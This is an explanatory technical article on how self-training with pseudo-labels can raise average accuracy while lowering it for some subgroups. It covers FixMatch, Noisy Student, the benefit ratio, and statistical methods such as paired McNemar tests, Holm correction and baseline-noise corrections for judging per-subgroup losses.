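# How self-training on pseudo-labels helps some subgroups and hurts others, and how to measure it

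## How self-training works and why the average can hide a loss

Self-training is a form of semi-supervised learning, the family of machine-learning methods that combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. A classifier first learns from the examples that people have labelled. It then predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. Self-training usually raises average accuracy, but it can also lower accuracy for one kind of object or one group of speakers, and the average won't show that loss.

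Labels are scarce because people have to make them, and sometimes only an expert can. Medical data may need a doctor to label it (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020, *FixMatch*), and a single label may require expensive machinery and the combined judgement of several experts (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019, *MixMatch*). Unlabelled data is more plentiful. Hundreds of thousands of motion-triggered wildlife cameras are running worldwide, but people have labelled the pictures from only a small fraction of them (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*). The same paper adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets in WILDS, a collection of datasets from real applications, making each one 3 to 13 times larger.

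### The loop

In its classic form self-training goes like this:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples alone. This is the baseline model, and in the next step it acts as the teacher.
2. Run the teacher over the unlabelled examples. For each one it gives a probability for every class.
3. Where the highest probability reaches a chosen level, the confidence threshold, keep that class as the pseudo-label. Set the other examples aside.
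4. Train a student model on the labelled and the pseudo-labelled examples together.
5. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

An example that fails the confidence threshold in one round may pass in the next, as the model becomes more confident about it. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, write that self-training can do as well as training on true labels if the confident predictions are correct and the updated model gradually becomes more confident about the remaining examples. Both conditions can hold for one part of the data and fail for another. A teacher might be right in 99 percent of its confident predictions about cars and 70 percent of those about dogs, but self-training would treat both sets of pseudo-labels the same way.

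The usual explanation for why a model can learn from its own guesses is that data form clusters whose members mostly share a class. In *Pseudo-Label*, the workshop paper that coined the term, Lee (2013) argued that training on the most probable class makes the model more certain about unlabelled data. This moves the boundary between classes out of crowded regions and into the gaps. The error rate on handwritten digits fell from 8.57 to 5.03 percent with 600 labelled examples and the rest of the training set unlabelled, and from 21.89 to 16.15 percent with 100 labelled examples. But the argument depends on the clusters matching the classes. Where a group of examples lies closer to the wrong cluster, the same training makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, which researchers call confirmation bias.

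Self-training has been applied since the 1960s, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites David Yarowsky's 1995 work among the forerunners of pseudo-labelling. Lee's version had no confidence threshold, so every unlabelled example received its most probable class as its label. To protect against bad early labels, the basic set-up gave the unlabelled data no weight for the first 100 passes through the data, then raised the weight slowly until the 600th.

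### The FixMatch rule

FixMatch (2020) is the standard example of self-training with a confidence threshold. In *CoVar*, Liu, He and Liu (2026) still present FixMatch's rule as the typical form of confidence-based selection, but they argue that confidence alone is unreliable, especially for minority classes.

For each unlabelled picture *u*, FixMatch makes two altered copies. The weak copy, α(*u*), is the picture with at most a mirror flip and a small shift. The strong copy, 𝒜(*u*), is a heavily distorted version. The model predicts class probabilities *q* for the weak copy, and the rule is:

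$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_y q(y) \quad \text{if } \max_y q(y) \ge \tau; \qquad \text{otherwise ignore } u.$$

Here τ is the confidence threshold, which Sohn and colleagues set at 0.95 in most of their experiments. The model then has to give the same answer for the strong copy. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, has one part for labelled data and one for unlabelled data:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

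$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbf{1}\big(\max q_b \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

$$\ell = \ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$$

*B* is the number of labelled examples *x* in a batch, and *p* is the true label of each. There are μ times as many unlabelled examples, or 448 with the published settings of *B* = 64 and μ = 7. The model's predicted probabilities are *p*ₘ(*y* | ·). *H* is the cross-entropy, which for a single target class is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that class. **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, and λᵤ, here 1, is the weight of the unlabelled part.

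Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the weak copy of a picture. That passes the threshold, so "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. If the model gives "cat" only 0.60 on the strong copy, the picture adds −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, to the sum. If the probability on the weak copy had been 0.90, the picture would have added nothing to the sum but still counted in the denominator, so a group of examples that rarely passes the threshold contributes little to this half of the training.

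The strong copy matters because without it the model would only have to reproduce its answer on the same copy that produced it. An accepted example could then add at most −ln 0.95, about 0.05, to the loss, leaving the model little to learn. Sohn and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 250 labelled pictures. Plain pseudo-labelling misclassified 49.78 percent of the test pictures, while FixMatch misclassified 5.07 percent.

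Two slightly older methods are similar. MixMatch averages the model's predictions over several altered copies of an example, sharpens the average to raise the leading class's probability, and then blends labelled and unlabelled examples, labels included, into new training examples. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced UDA, which trains the model to give matching probabilities for an example and a strongly altered copy. UDA skips examples below a confidence threshold (0.8 for CIFAR-10, 0.5 for the larger ImageNet collection).

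The UDA paper also has a piece of theory that bears on small groups. Draw a line between any two examples when an alteration can turn one into the other. If alterations never change the true class, a label on one example can spread along the lines to everything connected with it, and a connected cluster without a single labelled example stays in the dark. With *m* labelled examples, the chance that the method cannot infer a new example's label is

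$$\sum_i P_i\,(1-P_i)^m,$$

where *P*ᵢ is the probability that a labelled example falls in cluster *i*. Take a cluster that holds 1 percent of the data, and 100 labels drawn at random. The chance that none of them lands in it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 percent. This is an idealised picture, since it leaves out wrong pseudo-labels altogether, but it already puts small and distinctive groups at a disadvantage.

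### Fixed and renewed teachers

In FixMatch, the same network is both the teacher and the student. Each pseudo-label is used for only one batch. The next time the image appears, the network has changed slightly and labels it again. Lee's method also worked this way.

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that keeps the teacher fixed for a whole round. A teacher trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs assigns pseudo-labels to a collection of unlabelled pictures. A student at least as large then learns from both sets, while random distortions of the pictures and randomly disabled parts of the network make its task harder than the teacher's was. The trained student becomes the teacher for the next round. The best model, produced after three rounds, reached 88.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, with 2.9 points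 of its gain coming from self-training and 0.5 from a bigger network. The unlabelled collection began with about 300 million pictures and was filtered to keep those for which a small network gave its chosen class a probability above 0.3, a much lower threshold than FixMatch's 0.95.

Xie and Luong's team had a reason for preferring a fixed teacher. A model that labels data while it is still learning labels badly at the start, and in their preliminary trials on ImageNet such methods worked less well. There is also a middle course, in which the teacher is a running average of the student. *SRA-Seg* (2026), a method for outlining structures in medical images, updates it after every step by

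$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}},$$

where θ stands for a network's weights. With α at 0.99, for instance, the teacher would move one hundredth of the way towards the student each time.

A fixed teacher produces a complete list of pseudo-labels, so anyone studying a particular group can check that group's labels before a student trains on them. However, the teacher's mistakes remain in the labels for the whole round. When labels are updated continually, mistakes can be corrected or become entrenched within minutes, and there is no list to check unless the training code saves one.

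### Pseudo-labels in 2025 and 2026

Since FixMatch, most image classifiers have come to start from a large model pretrained on millions or billions of images. Zhang and colleagues found that, with such a starting point, FixMatch and three related methods gave little advantage over careful training on the labelled examples alone, and sometimes reduced accuracy. Simple self-training did help when it used pseudo-labels pooled from several different pretrained models. A comparison against a weak baseline model will therefore overstate the benefit of self-training, and the older results above, though large, come from networks that were mostly trained from scratch.

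The audio component of Alibaba's speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR learned from about 40 million hours of pseudo-labelled speech, mostly Chinese and English, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). For a later model in the series, the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes transcripts produced by several existing recognisers. Training on other models' labels is not strictly self-training, but the student can still learn the teacher's mistakes. *Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR* (2026) reports much smaller experiments, with as little as three hours of labelled Swahili plus pseudo-labelled audio filtered at a confidence threshold of 75 percent.

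Work on images still uses a fixed teacher. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) trains SAM 3, a general-purpose vision model, on the labelled images, then runs it once over the unlabelled ones and uses its confident detections as pseudo-labels for a detector. Noisy Student is still used for photographs of the retina, where *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that a student will reproduce the teacher's errors if it gives good and bad pseudo-labels equal weight.

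Gains also vary considerably between populations. In *Unified Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Tadevosyan, Karpov and colleagues (2025) cut the share of wrongly transcribed words by 18 to 40 percent for Portuguese, 5 to 16 percent for Armenian and 2 to 8 percent for Spanish. They reported each language separately, but a single average across groups within one dataset could hide the same spread.

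### Subgroups and the average

A subgroup is any part of the data whose accuracy researchers report separately. Some subgroups are classes, the categories the model learns to tell apart, such as cat, dog and lorry. Others never appear in the labels. They may be finer categories within a class, such as breeds of dog, or they may include examples from several classes. In one WILDS dataset, the model predicts whether a tissue slide contains a tumour, and the subgroups are the hospitals that made the slides. In another, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the subgroups are demographic.

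Every pseudo-label names a class, so anyone can count the accepted "dog" labels, even if some of those pictures show cats. Noisy Student used this count to balance its training set at 130,000 pictures per predicted class. Subgroups such as breeds or hospitals can be counted only if someone has recorded them. A step that balances the classes could therefore pick 130,000 dog pictures, nearly all of one breed, and the class counts would not reveal the imbalance.

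An invented example shows how the average can hide a subgroup's loss. Three subgroups make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of the data, and self-training changes their accuracy as follows.

| Subgroup | Share of data | Baseline model | Self-trained model | Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 94% | +4 | +2.4 |
| B | 30% | 50% | 60% | +10 | +3.0 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 24% | −6 | −0.6 |
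| All | 100% | 72% | 76.8% | +4.8 | +4.8 |

Average accuracy rises from 72 to 76.8 percent, so on a test set of 10,000 examples the self-trained model gets 480 more right than the baseline. But C, already the weakest subgroup, loses 60 of its 300 correct answers. The average weights each subgroup's change by its share of the data, so C's six-point drop lowers the average by only 0.6 points. Even if the self-trained model got every example in C wrong, the average would still rise to 74.4 percent.

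In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) found the same pattern in a real training run. They trained MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and tracked its accuracy on each class. With 25 labelled pictures per class, "automobile" started high and kept improving, while "dog" started low and stayed low. When they cut the labels for half of the classes from 25 to 12 each, accuracy on "dog" fell during self-training. To measure these differences, they proposed the benefit ratio, which is a subgroup's gain from self-training as a fraction of the gain it would have had from true labels.

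## Measuring each subgroup's gain or loss

The benefit ratio compares three models, so it depends on how all three are trained and tested. If the baseline is trained less well than the self-trained model, every subgroup's gain will look too large, and changing the formula afterwards won't correct this.

### Setting up the comparison

A sound comparison goes like this:

1. Write down the subgroups before training anything, along with the measure that will decide whether self-training harmed one of them. Anyone who searches through a hundred possible groupings afterwards will find a loser by chance.
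2. Set aside a labelled test set that records each example's subgroup. Collect extra test examples for small subgroups, and weight each subgroup by its real share when computing the average.
3. Train the baseline, self-trained and full-label models with the same architecture, starting weights, data distortions and tuning effort. Choose settings on separate validation data.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements such as the order of the examples. If possible, also vary which examples carry labels.
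5. Run every model on the same test examples and save whether each answer was right. The totals alone are not enough for the best statistical test.

A self-trained model is best compared with a baseline trained on similarly distorted images, because the distortions can raise accuracy more than self-training does. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. A plain baseline reached 70.8 percent accuracy, and the same model trained on distorted copies of the slides reached 82.0 percent. Noisy Student, a self-training method that also used distortions, reached 86.7 percent. Of its 15.9-point gain over the plain baseline, 11.2 points can be attributed to the distortions and 4.7 to self-training.

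The choice of labelled examples also affects each class's accuracy. In *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) labelled four pictures per class in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Accuracy on a class such as cattle varied greatly depending on which four pictures were labelled. Their main experiments used three seeds but always the same labelled pictures, so the spread across seeds doesn't include this variation.

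### The benefit ratio

Zhu and colleagues define the benefit ratio of a subgroup 𝒫 as

$$\mathrm{BR}(\mathcal{P}) = \frac{a_{\text{self-trained}}(\mathcal{P}) - a_{\text{baseline}}(\mathcal{P})}{a_{\text{full-label}}(\mathcal{P}) - a_{\text{baseline}}(\mathcal{P})},$$

where *a* is a model's accuracy on that subgroup's test examples. A ratio of 1 means that self-training did as well as true labels would have done, and 0 means that it changed nothing. Below 0, the subgroup lost accuracy. A ratio above 1 means that the self-trained model beat the full-label model, which can happen by chance or because the self-training recipe suits that subgroup unusually well.

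In the invented example from the previous section, self-training took subgroup A from 90 to 94 percent, B from 50 to 60 and C from 30 to 24. Suppose the full-label model reaches 95, 85 and 75 percent. Then

$$\mathrm{BR}(A) = \frac{4}{5} = 0.80, \qquad \mathrm{BR}(B) = \frac{10}{35} \approx 0.29, \qquad \mathrm{BR}(C) = \frac{-6}{45} \approx -0.13.$$

Across the whole dataset, true labels would have raised accuracy from 72 to 90 percent, a gain of 18 points. Self-training raised it by 4.8 points, a ratio of 0.27 to that gain.

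Zhu and colleagues say an algorithm has an equalized benefit ratio if every subgroup has the same ratio. In the example, a common ratio of 0.5 would mean gains of 2.5 points for A, 17.5 for B and 22.5 for C, so the gap between A and C would shrink from 60 points to 40. But an algorithm that gave every subgroup a ratio of −0.2 would also satisfy the definition, even though it would make all of them worse off.

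The formula also fails when the full-label model does no better than the baseline. If the two have equal accuracy, the ratio is undefined. If the baseline scores 90 percent, the self-trained model 88 and the full-label model 89, the ratio is −2 divided by −1, or 2, which suggests a large gain even though self-training lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points.

Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a large language model learns from labels that a smaller model produced, uses the same formula. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it as the usual measure of success, called the "performance gap recovered". The lower reference is the small model and the upper one is the large model trained on true labels, so the gap reflects model size as well as label quality. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as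 invalid wherever the small model beats the upper reference, and the benefit ratio needs the same rule.

Most people who use self-training have no true labels for their unlabelled data, so they can't train a full-label model. Zhu and colleagues suggest using other knowledge to estimate the highest accuracy each subgroup could reach, and using that estimate instead. It might come from a published model trained on similar data, or from how often experts agree about the subgroup's labels. Someone could also label a modest random sample from each subgroup, train the baseline on growing amounts of it, and extrapolate its accuracy. They could also test the procedure on a similar labelled dataset, although Zhu and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm that treats subgroups fairly on one dataset will do so on another.

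Whatever substitute is used for the ceiling, it makes sense to calculate the ratio with both a low and a high value. If B's ceiling could be anywhere from 70 to 95 percent, its ratio is between 0.50 and 0.22. For C, ceilings of 60 and 90 percent give ratios of −0.20 and −0.10. The sign stays the same as long as the ceiling is above the baseline, so you can establish that a subgroup lost without a full-label model.

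### Who gained more depends on the scale

Subgroup A has the higher benefit ratio, but self-training raised accuracy more in subgroup B, by ten percentage points compared with four in A.

A third scale is relative error reduction, the share of the baseline model's mistakes that self-training removed:

$$\frac{a_{\text{self-trained}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{100\% - a_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

This is the benefit ratio with a ceiling of 100 percent for every subgroup, so it needs no model trained on the full set of labels. But it treats every mistake as avoidable, which is unfair to a subgroup with many blurred pictures or ambiguous comments.

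| Subgroup | Change in points | Relative error reduction | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 40% | 0.80 |
| B | +10 | 20% | 0.29 |
| C | −6 | −9% | −0.13 |

Both relative measures divide by the room left for improvement, which is usually smaller for subgroups that start high. If two subgroups share a ceiling of 90 percent and each gains 10 points, the ratio is 0.25 for one that started at 50 percent and 0.50 for one that started at 70 percent. A finding that strong subgroups "benefit more" may therefore be partly a result of this division.

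Education researchers have met the same problem. They often use normalized gain, which divides a class's improvement by the improvement that was still possible. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared this measure with Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the spread of the scores. Using test scores from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses, they found that normalized gain favours groups with high starting scores. They also describe an earlier study in which men seemed to learn more than women on normalized gain but not on any other measure.

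The choice of scale can change whether a gap seems to have grown or shrunk. Self-training cut A's error rate from 10 to 6 percent and B's from 50 to 40. The difference between them shrank from 40 points to 34, but B's error rate went from 5 times A's to 6.7 times. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* describes the same pattern for disease rates that fall in every group, and notes that reviews of the subject usually recommend reporting both kinds of measure. For self-training, the change in points should come first, because it translates directly into right and wrong answers. The benefit ratio then shows what share of the possible improvement each subgroup received. C's loss appears on every scale, so it is a much safer finding than the ranking of A above B.

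### Summaries across subgroups

Three subgroups fit in a table, but a hundred classes need a summary. Each of the usual summaries leaves something out.

| Summary | Baseline model | Self-trained model | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 72% | 76.8% | Losses in small subgroups |
| Worst-group accuracy | 30% | 24% | Every other subgroup, and changes in which one is worst |
| Mean of the two worst subgroups | 40% | 42% | A loss in one that a gain in the other offsets |
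| Standard deviation across subgroups | 30.6 points | 35.0 points | Whether the weak rose or the strong fell |
| Subgroups that lost accuracy | – | 1 of 3, with 10% of the data | The size of the loss, and chance |

Worst-group accuracy is the most common summary after the average. It falls in the example, as it should, but it can also rise when a subgroup loses a lot of accuracy. Suppose self-training had taken C from 30 to 55 percent and B from 50 to 40. Worst-group accuracy would have risen from 30 to 40 percent, even though B lost 10 points and became the worst group. Anyone who reports this measure should name the worst group before and after self-training.

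With many small subgroups, the worst one may rank last because of bad luck on a few test examples. For product reviews, where each reviewer is a subgroup, Sagawa and colleagues instead reported the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. The mean accuracy of the worst *k* classes also depends less on any single class. Chen and colleagues reported this mean for FixMatch on CIFAR-100, starting from a pretrained network. Average accuracy rose from 48.2 percent for the baseline to 53.1 percent, but the ten worst classes averaged 0.3 percent and the twenty worst 1.0 percent. Measuring how self-training changed the weakest classes requires choosing them from the baseline's results and tracking those same classes, preferably on fresh test examples, because the worst classes can differ between models.

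Standard deviation has a different weakness: chance differences inflate it. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed this for the standard measures of spread, including the gap between the best and worst groups. For *K* groups with true accuracies μ and measured accuracies *Y*, the expected variance across groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2,$$

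where σₖ is the standard error of group *k*'s accuracy, meaning the typical size of its chance error. In one of their simulations, a model is exactly 80 percent accurate in each of 100 groups and there are 50 test examples per group. The true spread is zero, but chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the average σₖ² from the measured variance. A confidence interval needs a further correction because the usual method, the bootstrap, adds a second layer of chance variation by drawing new samples from the test examples with replacement and recalculating the measure each time. In 1,000 simulations where all groups were equally accurate, the ordinary 95 percent bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance. Subtracting the sampling variance twice, once for the original sample and once for the resampling, brought coverage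 to between 93 and 99.7 percent across four scenarios. On census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences between racial and age groups in one measure of performance, but the corrected intervals included zero.

Counting the subgroups that lost accuracy can also mislead, because nearly half of a hundred classes would show a small loss by chance even if self-training changed nothing. The count is useful when it includes only losses that are unlikely to be due to chance and is reported with the share of the population in those subgroups.

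### Is one subgroup's loss real?

Suppose the test set has 2,000 examples, of which 200 belong to C. The baseline model gets 60 of them right and the self-trained model gets 48 right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for such comparisons. If someone treats the two results as though they came from separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is

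$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{200}} \approx 0.044,$$

or 4.4 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a loss of 14.7 points to a gain of 2.7. On this calculation, C's loss could easily be chance.

But both models answered the same 200 questions, so we can compare their answers question by question. Suppose 20 answers changed from right to wrong, 8 changed from wrong to right, and the other 172 stayed the same. The standard error of the average change per question is then only 2.6 points, so the interval now runs from −11.1 to −0.9. This calculation requires the saved answers, because the totals of 60 and 48 don't show how many answers changed.

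McNemar's test works directly with the answers that changed. The exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used to compare two language models on Yiddish, leaves out every example on which both models were right or both were wrong. If neither model is better, each remaining example is equally likely to favour either of them, like a fair coin. For C, the question is how often 28 tosses would split 20 to 8 or more unevenly. The answer is a probability, or p-value, of about 0.036. There is also an approximate version with a small correction:

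$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|20-8|-1)^2}{20+8} \approx 4.3.$$

It gives a p-value of about 0.038. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 answers differ and the approximate test otherwise.

Pairing helps less when the models disagree on more examples. If 40 answers had turned wrong and 28 right, the loss would still be 6 points, but the p-value would be about 0.18. The numbers of answers that turned wrong and right are also worth reporting because a subgroup whose accuracy hasn't changed may still contain many examples that were answered correctly before and are now answered wrongly. C has 20 such examples.

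A test can also miss a real loss. If C's true loss is 6 points and about 14 percent of answers change, a test on 200 examples will detect the loss only about 60 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires roughly 300 examples, and the same chance of detecting a 3-point loss requires roughly 1,200. Readers can therefore conclude very little from "no significant loss" in a small subgroup unless the interval is also reported.

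The usual formula for the standard error fails at very low accuracies. If a model gets none of a class's 100 test pictures right, the formula gives zero, as though the result were certain. The Wilson interval, which evalci also provides, runs from 0 to 3.7 percent in this case.

Related test examples also need to be grouped when calculating the standard error. If C's 200 recordings come from ten speakers, they give much less information than recordings of 200 people. Miller grouped the 9,622 questions of a reading test by the 588 passages they referred to, which raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The same applies to pictures from one camera or slides from one patient.

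When more labelled test data is unavailable, unlabelled data can make the estimates more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) introduces Infairness, a method that fills in missing labels statistically and averages over each group's much larger unlabelled set. The gain in precision depends on how well the method fills in the labels. When evaluating self-training, the test data should be separate from the unlabelled data the model learned from, since the model may have become confident in its own mistakes on that data.

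### Many subgroups and several runs

If self-training changed none of 20 subgroups, testing each at the 5 percent level gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm, provided the tests are independent. The Holm procedure keeps that chance to at most 5 percent. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, requires the first to be below 0.05/*m*, the second to be below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. *LLMAdBench* (2026) combines this procedure with McNemar's test to compare language models.

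In the example, A and B both show gains with p-values far below 0.001, so C's p-value of 0.036 only has to be below 0.05 to be significant. If C were one of 20 subgroups and the other 19 showed no gain or loss, the same result would not be significant, because the threshold would be 0.0025. This is a good reason to keep the list of subgroups short, or to name in advance the few that matter most.

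Comparing several self-training methods multiplies the number of tests again. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to the scores of all the systems, with terms for the difficulty of each question or group of questions. The paper applies this method to six language models and 1,497 shared questions, and concludes that rankings hold only after an analyst accounts for both the pairing of scores by question and the number of comparisons.

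A small p-value for one pair of trained models shows that those two models differ, but it doesn't show that the method harms C, because another seed might produce a different result. If C's accuracy changes by −6, −1, −9, +2 and −4 points in five runs, the average change is −3.6 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3 and a 95 percent confidence interval of −8.9 to +1.7. The model from the first run did harm C, and anyone deciding whether to deploy it should consider that. It is still uncertain whether the method tends to harm C, and more runs would help settle this.

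However, all five runs share C's 200 test examples, so if those happen to be unusual, the average will be off no matter how many seeds are used. A bootstrap that resamples both the runs and the test examples can reflect both kinds of uncertainty, although with three or five runs it gives only a rough estimate.

### Unstable ratios

The benefit ratio is also sensitive to measurement error, because it divides by the measured gap between the baseline and full-label models. A's gap is only 5 points. If A's measured full-label accuracy had been 94 percent, its ratio would have been 1.00, and at 96 percent it would have been 0.67. The same one-point error hardly changes C's ratio, which stays between −0.14 and −0.13. The ratio is therefore least reliable for subgroups whose baseline accuracy is already close to their full-label accuracy.

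This ratio is unreliable when the gain from full labels is small compared with the variation across seeds. On online comments, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 66.6 percent for the baseline, 66.9 for a model trained with Lee's pseudo-label method and 69.4 for a full-label model. Self-training therefore gained 0.3 points and full labels gained 2.8, a ratio of 0.11. But the standard deviation across seeds was 1.6 points for the baseline and 2.6 for the self-trained model, so the true ratio could be clearly negative or close to 1.

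The size of the test set matters in the same way. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compares its results on 500 mathematics problems with results on 5,000. The gap between the weak model and the upper reference went from 8.2 points to 10.8. The paper describes the smaller set as good enough for its purposes, but a change of nearly a third in that denominator would matter a great deal when comparing subgroups.

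Zhu and colleagues found an extreme case in the Jigsaw collection of online comments, which they divided into eight subgroups based on which of four gender categories a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. With unbalanced data, the benefit ratio averaged 11.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 88.5 points across the subgroups. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 12.9 points. For subgroups based on race, the standard deviation was 25.6 points for accuracy and 19.3 points for the benefit ratio.

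A tiny denominator in one gender subgroup could produce this pattern. If seven of the eight subgroups had identical ratios, the eighth would only have to differ from them by about 250 points. The smallest subgroup had 374 comments. A tenth of these, or 37, would be for testing, so a single comment would move the subgroup's accuracy by 2.7 points. When Zhu and colleagues balanced the data, the standard deviation of the ratio fell to 34.2 points. That may reflect fairer training, but it could also mean that one gap had moved away from zero. The accuracies behind each ratio would show which explanation is right, so a report should always give them with the ratio. Where the interval for the gap includes zero, it's better to leave the ratio out.

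### Noise in the baseline

Researchers often plot each subgroup's benefit ratio against its baseline accuracy. Many of Zhu and colleagues' plots slope upward, which is the "rich get richer" pattern. But the benefit ratio is itself calculated from baseline accuracy, so an error in measuring baseline accuracy moves a point along both axes.

Write *b*, *s* and *f* for the accuracies of the baseline, self-trained and full-label models. If *s* and *f* stay fixed, the ratio *R* changes with *b* as follows:

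$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial b} = \frac{s-f}{(f-b)^2}.$$

When the self-trained model is less accurate than the full-label one, a baseline that measures too high by chance makes the ratio too low. For example, two subgroups might both have true accuracies of 50 percent for the baseline, 60 for the self-trained model and 80 for the full-label model, which gives a ratio of 0.33. If the baseline measures 54 percent in one subgroup and 46 in the other, the ratios become 0.23 and 0.41. The subgroup with the lower measured baseline then appears to benefit more, purely by chance.

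This kind of noise tilts the plot downwards, so it can weaken or hide a "rich get richer" pattern. It can create the pattern only if the self-trained model outperforms the full-label model.

Other kinds of luck affect the ratio differently. An easy batch of test examples that raises all three accuracies by 4 points leaves the ratio at 0.33. A lucky choice of labelled examples may raise the baseline and self-trained accuracies by 4 points each without helping the full-label model, which raises the ratio to 10/26, or 0.38. This makes the plot look more like "rich get richer", as does dividing by a smaller gap. An upward slope in the ratio is stronger evidence of that pattern if the gains in points also rise with baseline accuracy.

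Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades. Trials of blood-pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked best in patients with the highest initial pressure, but the link disappeared under a more suitable analysis, as Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) note in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*. If two measurements are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the first one and the change between them is −0.71, even when there is no real effect. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, found that percentage changes also give misleading results.

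The simplest protection is to measure the baseline a second time. For self-training, that means training extra baseline models with other seeds and testing them on a separate half of the test set. One set of results places each subgroup on the horizontal axis, and the other is used to compute the ratio. Errors in the two sets are then no longer correlated, although noise on the horizontal axis still flattens the slope somewhat.

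For changes in points, Chiolero and colleagues also describe a correction by Blomqvist:

$$\text{corrected slope} = \frac{\text{measured slope} + k}{1-k},$$

where *k* is the share of the variance in baseline accuracy that comes from measurement error. If the measured slope is −0.30 and *k* is 0.20, the corrected slope is −0.125, so most of the apparent advantage of weak subgroups was noise. The correction requires a good estimate of *k*, which repeated baseline runs can supply, and it doesn't carry over directly to the benefit ratio.

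### What to report

The table below shows one possible compact report for the invented example. The accuracies, intervals and changed answers come from one pair of trained models on the 2,000 test examples, and the last column gives the results of five runs.

| Subgroup (test examples) | Baseline / self-trained / full-label | Change in points (95% interval) | Answers turned wrong / right | Holm-adjusted p | Benefit ratio | Mean change over five runs (standard deviation) |
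|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,200) | 90 / 94 / 95% | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) | 30 / 78 | < 0.001 | 0.80 | +3.8 (0.6) |
| B (600) | 50 / 60 / 85% | +10.0 (6.5 to 13.5) | 30 / 90 | < 0.001 | 0.29 | +9.1 (1.5) |
| C (200) | 30 / 24 / 75% | −6.0 (−11.1 to −0.9) | 20 / 8 | 0.036 | −0.13 | −3.6 (4.3) |
| All (2,000) | 72 / 76.8 / 90% | +4.8 (3.2 to 6.4) | 80 / 176 | – | 0.27 | +4.7 (0.7) |

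## What experiments show about who gains and who loses

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained the three models needed to calculate the benefit ratio, then calculated it for the subgroups in five datasets. They used MixMatch and UDA on images, and UDA and MixText on text. MixText resembles MixMatch, but it blends the network's internal representations of two passages because sentences can't be averaged word by word.

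### Subgroups of equal size

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Subgroups | Test examples per subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | The 10 classes | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 broad kinds of object | 100 finer categories | 100 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 topics of question | The 10 classes | 5,000 |
| AG News | 4 kinds of news story | The 4 classes | 1,900 |
| Jigsaw | Whether a comment is toxic | 8 combinations of race and toxicity, 8 of gender and toxicity | About 142 and 314 |

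A subgroup can fall behind even when it is no smaller than the others. In the main experiments, all subgroups had the same number of labelled examples and the same number of unlabelled ones, yet the benefit ratio tended to rise with baseline accuracy. On CIFAR-10 (25 or 50 labels per class) and Yahoo! Answers (100 or 200), the classes with the highest baseline accuracy received the largest share of the gain that true labels would have brought them. Some of the weakest classes had ratios close to zero.

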